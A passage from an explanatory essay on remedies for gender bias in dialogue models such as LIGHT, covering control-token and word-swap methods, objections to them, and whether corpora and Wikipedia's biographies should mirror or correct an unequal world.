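The researchers also collected 100 conversations between people and each model, with the combined model's label always set to "none". Evaluators who compared pairs of conversations found it significantly harder to guess the gender of the combined model's character, and rated the two models as about equally engaging. The label nearly guarantees the difficulty in guessing gender, since a character who never says "my husband" gives fewer clues. The engagement ratings are more informative, because the model could have avoided gendered words by producing dull replies.

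Eaton and Naghavi confirmed that the labels control gendered words. When the human reply had only female words, 2% of the gendered words in their combined model's replies were male, compared with 97% when the human reply had only male words. They didn't repeat the tests of offensiveness or engagement, so the evidence for those results comes from the original study.

### Objections to these remedies

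Using fewer gendered words doesn't necessarily make a portrayal fairer. LIGHT's stereotyped conversation between the wife and the merchant has no gendered words, so a model set to use none could have written it.

Balancing gendered words can also produce replies that say little about a female character. In the conversation where an angel gives her name as Abigail, the combined model answered, "i am the queen's daughter!" The reply has two female words and no male ones, but we learn only who the character's mother is. Dinan and colleagues could reply that their new personas address this problem directly, though 507 dialogues are few compared with the more than 10,000 they are meant to correct.

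The neutral "none" label may also remove references to women along with references to men. Where the only gendered words in the human replies were female, they made up 4.03% of the text. With that label, gendered words fell to 0.22%.

Readers may imagine men when a text doesn't specify gender. In the published version of their paper, Dinan and colleagues cite research on androcentrism, the tendency to treat men as the standard for people in general, and warn that generic text might encourage it. Their evaluation doesn't show whether it did, because they report how hard it was to guess a character's gender but not how often evaluators guessed "man". Developers can instead use the labels to make the same model mention women.

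These remedies also miss insults that aren't on the word list, such as "hag" and "wench". One LIGHT character admires "a sultry wench with fire in her eyes". A program that swaps only listed words would change "her" to "his" but leave "wench" unchanged. A line such as "Begone, hag!" would go into the bin for replies with no gendered words, so the model would learn that the insult is acceptable in neutral conversation. Dinan and colleagues suggest replacing the word list with a classifier that detects sexism or bias. A good enough classifier would catch more insults, but they stress that sexism is hard to define and detect.

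Another objection is that a remedy may hide an association without removing it. Hossain and colleagues summarise a 2019 study by Gonen and Goldberg, which found that popular remedies reduced the measured bias in word embeddings, but words with similar gender associations still clustered together. For example, "nurse" could be equally close to "he" and "she" while remaining close to other jobs that people associate with women. A test that compares "nurse" only with the pronouns would not detect this.

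This finding may not apply to a chatbot trained on new text, but control tokens raise a similar concern. The model must still distinguish male from female words to follow the labels, and changing one label brings the male share back to 98%. This is acceptable if the aim is to control what the model says, but it would be misleading to describe the model as having no gender associations.

### Whether a corpus should mirror the world or correct it

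A more basic objection is that rebalancing makes text less accurate about an unequal world. A review of research on Wikipedia's gender gap (Ferran-Ferrer, Boté-Vericad and Minguillón, 2023) lists "the mirror effect" and "the systemic problem" among the explanations for the gap. If Wikipedia only reflected inequality elsewhere, its editors might seem to have nothing to correct.

Koren (2025), in *Women are somewhat under-represented on the English-language Wikipedia*, argues that a target of 50% for women's share of biographies ignores how unequal history has been. He examined lists of the topics that Wikipedia's editors consider most important. Women were 8.2% of the 110 people on a list of 1,000 topics, 10.2% of the 1,955 people on a list of 10,000, and 16.8% of the 14,645 people on a list of 50,000. A list of everyone who has ever lived would be about half women. Koren therefore expects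 women's share to rise as an encyclopedia covers more people, and estimates that it should be a little over 25% at two million biographies.

Koren calls the exercise "rather pseudo-scientific", and the estimate depends heavily on how women's share changes between a list of 14,645 people and all 117 billion. If the share rose by the same amount each time the list became ten times longer, it would be about 27% at two million, but there is no evidence that it rises so evenly. The lists also come from Wikipedia's editors, so any bias in whom they consider important would lower the target.

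Even so, Koren's version of the mirror argument supports writing more biographies of women. To raise women's share of biographies to 25% from the June 2026 figures, editors would have to add about 130,000 biographies of women and none of men. Adding women who qualify but have been left out makes an encyclopedia both more complete and more balanced.

The two aims conflict when balance requires leaving people out. Yunus and colleagues compare Wikipedia with the world's population, which is about half female, and suggest that editors might decide to stop adding male astronauts for a time. They also describe a role for "deletionists", editors who favour removing articles, who could delete articles about the over-represented gender. This would raise women's share without telling readers about any more women, and it would exclude men who meet the same standard.

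Small encyclopedias have more freedom in choosing whom to cover because they can't cover everyone who qualifies. *Global gender differences in Wikipedia readership* (2020) reports that most biographies on the Welsh Wikipedia are about women. Koren's method would set a target of about 10% women for small editions, because he assumes that they should cover the most important people first. Welsh editors can reasonably reject that assumption and choose women from the many notable people who still have no article. The Welsh edition's readers were still mostly men, so equal coverage doesn't guarantee an equal audience.

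It is less clear what a dialogue dataset should represent. LIGHT describes an invented world, so its characters have no real population to match. Reddit conversations reflect what users chose to write, which may differ from both the population and the facts.

The right answer also depends on what a model is doing. A model asked who held an office should give the true answer, however unequal the history. If it is asked for a story about an unnamed engineer, there is no true answer, and it could write about men and women equally often or follow employment figures. If 80% of engineers were men, following the figures would still mean writing about a woman in one story out of five. Swapping words throughout the training data applies one policy to both kinds of request, whereas a label lets a developer balance the stories without changing answers about history.
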